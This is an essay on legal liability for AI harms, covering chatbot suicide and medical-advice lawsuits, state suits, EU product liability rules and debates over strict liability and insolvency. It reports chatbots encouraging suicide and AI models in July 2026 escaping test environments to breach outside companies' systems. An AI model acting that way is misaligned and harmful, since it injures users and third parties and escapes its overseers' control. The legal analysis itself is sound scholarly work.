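Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. He exchanged romantic and sexual messages with chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters. In February 2024, he killed himself moments after a last conversation with one of them. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

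In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She rejected a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

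To decide whether the app was a product, Conway separated its design from its content. Garcia complained about what the chatbots had said, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent material and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions in it. Ramakrishnan describes the decision as holding that such chatbots are products, but Conway's wording is narrower.

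The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words is also difficult to apply. A missing age check is clearly separate from anything a chatbot says, but a model's tendency to encourage a suicidal user is both a result of its design and a matter of the words it produces. The ruling does not settle how to classify that tendency.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model were expressive in the same way. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI tool.

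AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the decision a mistake, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes the decision's First Amendment analysis as cursory. The criticism has some force, because readers can have an interest in words regardless of who or what wrote them. However, Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech and could have returned to the question with more evidence.

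The ruling also shows how liability can extend to a chatbot developer's suppliers. Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which refused to release their earlier model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway held that Google would not be liable just because the founders used technology similar to what it had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and supplied computing services the app could not have existed without. If true, that could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, since its researchers had written about the dangers of such models.

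The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test Garcia's claims. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that four related cases were also settled. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the terms were undisclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

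A settlement costs the defendants something, so it is weak evidence that liability has a practical effect. It is even weaker evidence of what the law is. No jury heard the case, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with one federal trial judge's reading of Florida law. In an early blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope, although he also thought such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

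### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI hurried its safety testing and that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" for the 16-year-old. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible and says in its formal answer that he was already mentally ill. The case may therefore depend as much on causation as on the chatbot's quality. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day that November, and by Stan's count more than 20 were pending in June 2026.

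Later suits allege harm from medical advice. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Conway's distinction would help these plaintiffs less than it helped Garcia, because a dosing schedule is information, like the contents of the mushroom book, and no age check would have prevented the harm. The woman's parents accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence, which treats the chatbot more like a doctor than a product.

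In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the chatbot had convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the California courts have combined many of the group's earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding, which the new ones will probably join. A ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product could decide that issue for many families at once. The California state judge who refused to treat social media platforms as products was also handling a coordinated proceeding, so the families cannot count on the court following *Garcia*. As of early December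 2026, none of the OpenAI cases appears to have reached a verdict.

### The state attorneys general

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for suicides among its users and for playing a part in mass shootings. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and the penalties could total billions of dollars.

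Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix identify the main charge as false claims of safety, especially to parents. The examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. All nine state cases are pending.

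Most of this is consumer protection law, not tort law, although it can put similar pressure on a company. A state that sues over misleading claims does not ordinarily have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of many private suits. But a developer can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, for example by no longer describing its chatbot as safe for children, without changing the chatbot itself.

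### A defamation suit against Google

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over statements by Bard, its chatbot before Gemini. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Bard allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault against Starbuck, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case.

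Defamation law protects reputation, so Starbuck does not need to show that Bard is a product or that anybody was physically hurt. Adams applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions for later, including Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. Starbuck says he learned this from the chatbot. Chatbots often give unreliable accounts of their own workings, so this is weak evidence, but Adams thought it premature to rule out the theory before the parties had exchanged any documents. The decision shows that a court can handle a harm from AI with existing law, though it does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

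### What companies changed after the suits

In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce a new system for checking ages. The changes addressed one of the design faults alleged in the complaint. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine suit.

The timing fits the theory that liability makes companies more careful, but the companies also faced other pressures at the time. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children, and both companies were getting a lot of bad publicity. That same October, California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to take measures against sexually explicit material in conversations with users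 they know to be minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Nolan notes that Character.AI's changes may protect it from further legal action. This gives the company a motive but does not show that it was the decisive one. Internal records of the decision would be better evidence, but the settlement makes the public less likely to see them.

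SB 243 could simplify later cases. A plaintiff who relies on it can point to a specific duty that the operator violated, without first arguing over whether a chatbot is a product. Another California law from the same year bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Even if the suits caused the changes, the improvements were narrow. An age check may protect a teenager from a companion chatbot, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing a model's weights. Character.AI also made a consumer app, not the most capable models. Its response is therefore poor evidence of how lawsuits would affect a developer's work on larger dangers.

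### The European Union's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. This settles for the EU the main question that divides American courts. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

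An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court can consider that a system keeps learning after its release. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, harm to property or the loss of personal data. A child whom a chatbot had made mentally ill without physical injury could therefore have a claim that American negligence law often denies.

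The directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference would do something similar in American negligence law, though in its basic form it would only let the plaintiff's case reach a jury.

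The directive limits liability in two ways that matter for AI. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so damage caused by a chatbot's words raises the same problem as in *Garcia*. Companies also have a defence if they prove that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might try this defence when its model behaves in ways that current science cannot predict, although a court could answer that the general danger was well known. Member states may remove the defence.

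Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments and cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country is late, people injured there have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Products on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, so it will be some time before courts decide cases under the new ones.

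In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the product directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault, meaning carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. Claims outside the product directive, such as those for purely financial loss, therefore remain under the member states' differing negligence rules.

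### Harms that begin without a sale

American product liability requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, so it normally doesn't cover harm from stolen weights, models that escape during internal use, or non-commercial open releases. A chatbot that helped a paying customer build a weapon would meet this requirement, but the victims would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective.

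The requirement that a product be sold or distributed can seem arbitrary. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that never releases a certain model but uses it to promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim because nobody sold or distributed the model, but he might have one if the same conversation had taken place on the company's commercial chatbot.

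Courts could extend product liability to models given away for free, as some extended it from sales to leases. Ramakrishnan warns that this would expose people to liability who could have done little to make a model safer, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. If a developer that gives away a model counted as a distributor, so would a hobbyist who built the model into a free app. Judges could exempt hobbyists, but each such exception would make the law harder to predict.

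Recent suits over escaped AI agents rely on laws other than product liability. In the October complaints against OpenAI, Iowa included a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the July escape at OpenAI involved hundreds of agents and that the company noticed only days later. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law and want a court order, not damages. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they are trying to block further development of the most advanced models. They may have chosen the law more for that aim than because of the limits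 of product liability, but a product claim would have been hard to bring over agents that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

The European directive may reach somewhat further. It covers products that a company puts into service without selling, which might include a model that a developer uses only in its own business. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer whose unreleased model was stolen could also argue that it never put the model on the market or into service.

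## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for a neighbour's broken windows, however carefully they placed the charge. A similar rule makes the owner of a pet tiger liable if it bites someone. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful AI systems the same way. An injured person would then have to prove that the developer's model caused the kind of harm that makes creating such systems dangerous, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The rule would apply even if the model hadn't been sold, so it could cover one that escaped during a test.

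### The Restatement tests

A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The American Law Institute has published two tests for this. Section 520 of its Second Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors for the judge to weigh together:

1. *How high the risk of harm is.* Most conversations with a chatbot hurt nobody, and experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. But the Restatement's commentary accepts a fairly small chance if the possible harm is as great as that of a nuclear explosion.
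2. *How great the harm is likely to be.* This is the plaintiff's best factor, at least for a model that could help someone start an epidemic or disable a power grid.
3. *Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk.* Weil argues that nobody knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe. For a model with modest abilities, ordinary testing may be enough.
4. *Whether the activity is uncommon.* Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, though a great many people use one.
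5. *Whether the place is unsuitable.* Blasting is more dangerous in a city than in a desert. A model can do harm far from the computer it runs on, so this factor matters little, unless a judge applies it to the choice of network on which a developer runs a risky test.
6. *Whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.* Developers would point to AI's uses in medicine, science and software, and many judges would probably agree with them.

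Under Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it is not in common usage. The activity's value is no longer a separate factor, which helps someone suing over a technology as useful as AI.

Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the second condition, because it takes so much computing power. But Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to become common. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of that company's newest model, and that Chinese open-source models would have them within a year and a half. Even then, far fewer companies would train such models than use explosives. The Restatement's commentary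 is a bigger problem for Weil, because it treats supplying electricity and gas as common even when a single company does it, since the wires and mains reach most buildings. A developer could argue that a model used by millions of people every day is common in the same way.

The first condition is harder to meet for misuse than for accidents. If everyone involved took reasonable care, nobody would use a model to build a weapon. Courts have reasoned this way about guns. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. A model that escapes its developer's control fits the condition better, since it can do harm without anyone misusing it. Weil concedes that applying the doctrine to frontier AI would be a significant extension of existing law.

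A legislature could make that extension by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026), a draft that the advocacy group offers to US states, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault, even if the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the labs hold the evidence. Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference would address part of that concern while keeping the negligence standard. The bill does not cover routine harms, so families suing over chatbot deaths would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

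### Weil's case and its critics

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) objects to negligence because the precautions developers know about may not be good enough, and argues that only strict liability rewards the search for better ones. Suppose a model still poses $5 million of expected harm after its developer has installed every standard safeguard, and $1 million of research would find a way to cut that to $3 million. A strictly liable developer would spend $1 million to save $2 million. Under negligence, the research would save the developer nothing, at least until courts came to expect the new safeguard. A plaintiff could argue that failing to do the research was itself careless, but would then have to show what the research would have discovered.

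Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to nuclear waste, which stays hazardous whatever precautions people take.

Ramakrishnan's first concern is the scope of such a rule. A model that sends emails very efficiently also helps criminals spread malicious software, but he thinks very few courts would hold its developer liable for that. Supporters of strict liability can limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but courts then have to decide which capabilities qualify. He compares three that differ in how much harm they are likely to do: carrying out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure without human help, finding weaknesses in sophisticated software, and finding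 them in simple software. To draw a line, a judge would have to weigh the risk against the reasons for releasing the model, as courts already do in negligence cases. A statute could avoid this with a fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, but it would then cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Weil's second premise is that developers know the most about their models' risks. Weil expects strict liability to be easier to apply than negligence because courts don't have to decide afterwards whether a highly technical decision was reasonable.

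The developer of a general-purpose model may know more about it than anyone else, but it cannot foresee all the ways others might use or modify the model, and insurers would find the risk hard to price. For similar reasons, courts have refused to hold manufacturers of sound components liable for other companies' defective products. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient then gets the wrong diagnosis, he doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless it had reason to distrust the university.

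He also warns that fear of tort suits can discourage companies from investigating their models' dangers, because plaintiffs may use the results against them. This problem is arguably smaller under strict liability, where a plaintiff can win without showing what the company knew. But the results could still help plaintiffs prove causation or obtain punitive damages.

The remaining premise is that strict liability affects whether a developer proceeds, not only how much care it takes. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can do this too, but a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that releasing the model was unreasonable. A strictly liable developer expects to pay for whatever harm follows, so it has to compare that cost with what it hopes to earn. If much of the model's value goes to people who pay the developer nothing, this comparison could lead it to withhold a model whose total benefits exceed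 its harms.

### Benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan's most important objection, that strict liability ignores a model's benefits to outsiders, applies to dangerous capabilities as well as to answers about medicine doses. One of his examples is an open model that is good at finding flaws in software. Some attackers would use it, but hospitals, banks and volunteers who maintain free software could use it to repair their own systems. The US government's cybersecurity agency has said that security experts generally think open-source security tools do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that it is an open question whether this is true of AI models. If it is true, strict liability could block a release that would make the public safer. He adds that liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

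Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be able to bear the costs. The developer can raise its prices to cover its liability, and customers who value the model enough will still buy it. Suppose customers would pay up to $100 million for a model that costs $50 million to provide and does $20 million of expected harm to other people. A price of $70 million would cover both, so the developer would release the model. If the expected harm were $60 million, the total would be $110 million, more than customers would pay. The developer would then hold the model back, which Weil thinks is what society should want.

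This reply works when the people who benefit are the ones who pay. Suppose the more dangerous model would also prevent $30 million of losses for people who never buy it. The benefits are now $130 million and the costs are $110 million, so society would gain from the release. But the developer still cannot collect more than $100 million, so it holds the model back. The problem is worse for an open model, because the developer charges no price that it could raise to cover the costs.

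Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies, but he regards freedom from liability as a poorly targeted subsidy because it helps developers equally whether their models do a little or a lot for outsiders. Ramakrishnan's objection is strong for a free tool that defenders need, but weaker for a subscription chatbot whose users get most of the benefit. It is also weaker where the danger is a pandemic, because the benefits to outsiders would have to be enormous to justify even a small chance of one.

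### Duplicated insurance

Mark Geistfeld, Ramakrishnan's fellow reporter at the American Law Institute, has a different objection. Many scholars would make companies that sell AI strictly liable for the injuries it causes, and let the companies' insurers compensate the victims. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have insurance of their own. If an AI-controlled machine breaks someone's leg, their health insurance pays the hospital. Under strict liability the manufacturer's insurance covers the same injury, and customers pay for that policy through higher prices. The public ends up buying two policies against one injury. (Health insurers can often reclaim money from a damages award, which reduces the duplication but costs legal work.)

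Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make AI safer if carelessness is hard to prove. But the safety improvement has to be worth more than the added cost of insurance. If strict liability prevented $10 million of injuries a year but added $15 million a year to the cost of insurance, the people it was meant to protect would be $5 million a year worse off.

This is an objection to broad strict liability for ordinary injuries. It has less force against Weil's rule, which covers only abnormally dangerous systems and would create fewer duplicate claims. Health insurance would also replace little of what people would lose in a catastrophe. And some potential victims never buy AI products, so they would be protected without paying much of the higher prices.

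A few scholars would choose different rules for different uses of AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose a mix of negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation, depending on the setting and type of harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sketches a federal compensation scheme, similar to workers' compensation, that would replace state tort suits with fixed benefits. It would cover only some kinds of AI, and Logue would keep existing tort and fiduciary law for financial and legal advice.

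### Treating an AI agent like an employee

Some scholars would extend vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts, to AI agents. If an agent did something that would be a tort if a person did it, its developer or user would have to pay. The company would be strictly liable, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the agent had behaved wrongly. A customer cheated by an AI sales agent would also have a claim.

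Ramakrishnan accepts that advantage but thinks the comparison with an employee soon breaks down. Employers are liable only for torts connected with the job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies strikes up an unrelated conversation and defrauds a stranger, the fraud has little to do with its job. When someone downloads an open model and runs it privately, the model no longer works for its developer, even if the developer released it without safety training.

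Deciding whether an AI agent has been careless is harder still. A model may produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine. Some scholars suggest comparing its error rate with that of competent doctors, but once nearly all doctors use the model, their error rates will be about the same as its own. If an AI assistant that runs a house accidentally burns it down, there is no obvious human job to compare the assistant's work with.

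Vicarious liability could also let a careless developer escape liability. Suppose a user tricks a model into giving instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to need them for defence. If the model was as careful as a reasonable person would have been, there is no tort for which the developer could be vicariously liable, even if the developer should have been monitoring for such users. A negligence claim could cover that failure to monitor. But Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability would distort developers' choices even if it were added to negligence. Developers would have a reason to train the model to refuse suspicious requests instead of checking users' identities, because only the training affects whether the model behaves reasonably. He concludes that courts should judge the developer's conduct, not the model's. His examples are weaker objections to a narrow version of vicarious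 liability that covers only deliberate wrongs, such as fraud and hacking.

### The July 2026 intrusions

The OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had breached three companies. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Anthropic had told the models in some of these tests that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error meant it was not. The harm seems to have been modest, consisting of copied data and presumably the cost of investigating and repairing the breaches. There is no report of physical injury.

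The organisations whose systems the models entered could sue in tort without being customers of OpenAI or Anthropic. In a negligence suit, they would ask how the developer had contained and monitored its models. Anthropic's configuration error is an ordinary mistake that a jury could easily understand. Breaking into a stranger's computers would probably count as a malfunction under at least one of Ramakrishnan's tests. The main obstacle is that copied data and staff time may count as purely financial harm, which negligence law seldom covers.

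Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to prevent AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it could help Hugging Face, but it might not help the victims of Anthropic's models. A person who sincerely believed that a target was simulated would probably lack the intention that hacking law requires, so the model's conduct might not count as a crime either. It would be strange to excuse Anthropic for this reason, since its own mistake caused the false belief. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty based on clear expectations of safety, avoids this problem.

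Product liability would probably not apply to either company's internal tests. Vicarious liability would fit the OpenAI case better. A human security tester who broke into another company's systems to complete an assignment would commit a tort in the course of work, and the employer would probably have to pay. In the Anthropic case, the simulated setting would again complicate the claim.

The victims have a stronger claim to strict liability because both developers were running the models themselves, so the courts' reluctance to hold sellers liable would not matter. But the Restatement rule covers only physical harm, and a judge would also have to find that testing such models is highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. Anthropic's intrusions are poor evidence of this, because a correct configuration would apparently have prevented them. OpenAI's would be better evidence if its precautions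 met the highest standards of the time, which a court would have to investigate. The Future of Life Institute's bill would presumably not help the victims, since it covers only catastrophic harm.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts

The victims might also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which allows private suits as well as prosecutions. Techdirt reports a general view that the July intrusions probably did not violate it, because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. The best-known contrary example is Robert Morris, who was convicted after his computer worm disabled much of the early internet in 1988, although he had not meant to do so much damage. But he had deliberately released a program that would enter other people's computers.

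On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a related question in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued when Perplexity refused. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but the Ninth Circuit set it aside.

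Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court took that to mean a person. It considered the assistant, "however advanced", a tool. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law so broadly that it might criminalize ordinary users of such browsers.

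The decision depended on how the product worked, and another design might lead to a different result. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service through contract law. The law firm Shumaker notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for its agent's conduct. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

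The July intrusions differ from the Amazon case because no outside customer was directing the models. If an AI agent is only a tool, the developer is its user in an internal test. The developer could still answer that it never intended to access anyone's computers, but a negligence claim does not require that intention. The court's view that an agent is a tool fits a negligence claim well, because the developer is then responsible for how it used a dangerous tool. It fits vicarious liability less well, because a tool cannot commit a tort for which an employer would be liable.

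## Harms that no one can pay for or undo

Liability makes a developer careful only if the developer expects to pay for the harm it does. A developer may not expect to pay for a catastrophe because it would have too little money, no court would be left to order payment, or payment could not restore what the victims lost.

A harm may be too large for the developer to pay for, leave no court to sue in, or be impossible to undo, and each of these can happen without the others. If a pandemic killed a million Americans, the courts would probably keep working, but no developer could pay for the deaths. If a group used AI to seize power and closed the courts, nobody could sue the developer, even though it might have plenty of money. When Character.AI and Google settled with Megan Garcia, the courts were working and the defendants could offer money, but no sum could bring back her son. In the AXRP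 interview, Weil groups extinction, the collapse of the legal system and uninsurable losses together as harms that ordinary damages cannot address. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. More insurance would help the victims of a pandemic, for example, but not people who have no court to sue in.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay the damages it may come to owe. Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can lose at most y treats any larger harm h as if it were y. If it spends x on care and the probability of harm is then p(x), it minimises x + p(x)y rather than the full expected cost, x + p(x)h, and so spends too little on care. It also does too much of the dangerous activity and has less reason to buy liability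 insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages it would never have paid.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. If the developer's assets and insurance total $50 billion, that is the most it can pay, and its expected liability is only $5 million. Liability alone therefore gives it reason to spend only 1% of what removing the risk is worth. A $20 million safeguard that removed the whole risk would prevent expected harm worth 25 times its cost, but a developer motivated only by liability would not buy it. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the developer's expected liability would still be $5 million.

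The economist T. Randolph Beard found an effect in the other direction, which makes care cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. If an accident bankrupts the company, it loses all its money anyway, and part of what it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its victims. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that this effect matters less as accidents become less likely. In the example, bankruptcy has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the discount on a $20 million safeguard would be at most $2,000.

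Trout also cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem occurs in practice. One, by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), found signs that companies facing large liabilities had moved hazardous work into small firms. An AI developer could try something similar by putting its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with few assets.

### Negligence and strict liability near insolvency

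In Shavell's analysis, negligence also has an advantage over strict liability. In the earlier example, a $2 million safeguard halves a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. If the developer has only $300 million, under strict liability it expects to pay $3 million without the safeguard and $1.5 million with it. The safeguard saves $1.5 million but costs $2 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a developer with the safeguard owes nothing, so the safeguard saves the full $3 million and the developer buys it.

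Ramakrishnan uses this reasoning against strict liability for AI catastrophes. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. A strictly liable developer goes bankrupt in either disaster, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a jury might decide that a developer who chose the safer release was careful, and the company would survive. He adds that negligence also lets a company's lawyers argue more persuasively to its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin.

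The example keeps the chance of disaster at 1% and changes only its size. A strictly liable developer would still have a reason to reduce its chance of going bankrupt. The incentive under negligence is also limited, since no company will spend more to avoid liability than it would expect to pay if it were careless.

Ramakrishnan's second example shows how low that limit can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between safety regimes that cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The possible catastrophe would cause $200 billion in damage.

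| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of care plus expected harm | Cost of care plus expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime instead. He is right about the advanced regime, provided courts accept it as reasonable care. The developer would then spend $50 million and owe no damages, which is better than an expected cost of $60 million.

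However, no negligence rule makes the comprehensive regime worthwhile for the developer, because it costs $200 million and the developer can always choose the basic regime and expect to lose at most $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive regime, as the Hand formula implies, the advanced regime would no longer protect the developer from liability, and the developer would return to the basic one. Applying the formula correctly would therefore produce less safety than requiring only the advanced regime.

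Negligence therefore has a real advantage when the harm is moderately more than a company could pay, but little advantage when the harm is a hundred times what it could pay. In the $5 trillion example, the developer would spend no more than $5 million under either rule.

### What developers own and what insurers cover

Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies topped out at around $10 billion. Judging by Trout's figures, this is about the right order of magnitude. The largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions. Some companies hold several, but Trout thinks nobody's total cover exceeds $20 billion. US insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion for all property and casualty policies, so a single $5 trillion catastrophe would cost more than four times that amount.

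AI developers seem to have much less cover than that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

Trout asked whether each leading developer could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. The figures are from mid-2025.

| Developer | Finances | Could it pay $20 billion? |
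|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear, because it would have to raise the money |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; founder worth about $374 billion | More likely than the other start-ups |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion; revenue of about $2 billion a year | Doubtful, unless investors helped |
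| Mistral | Valued at about $6 billion; revenue of about $30 million a year | Probably not |

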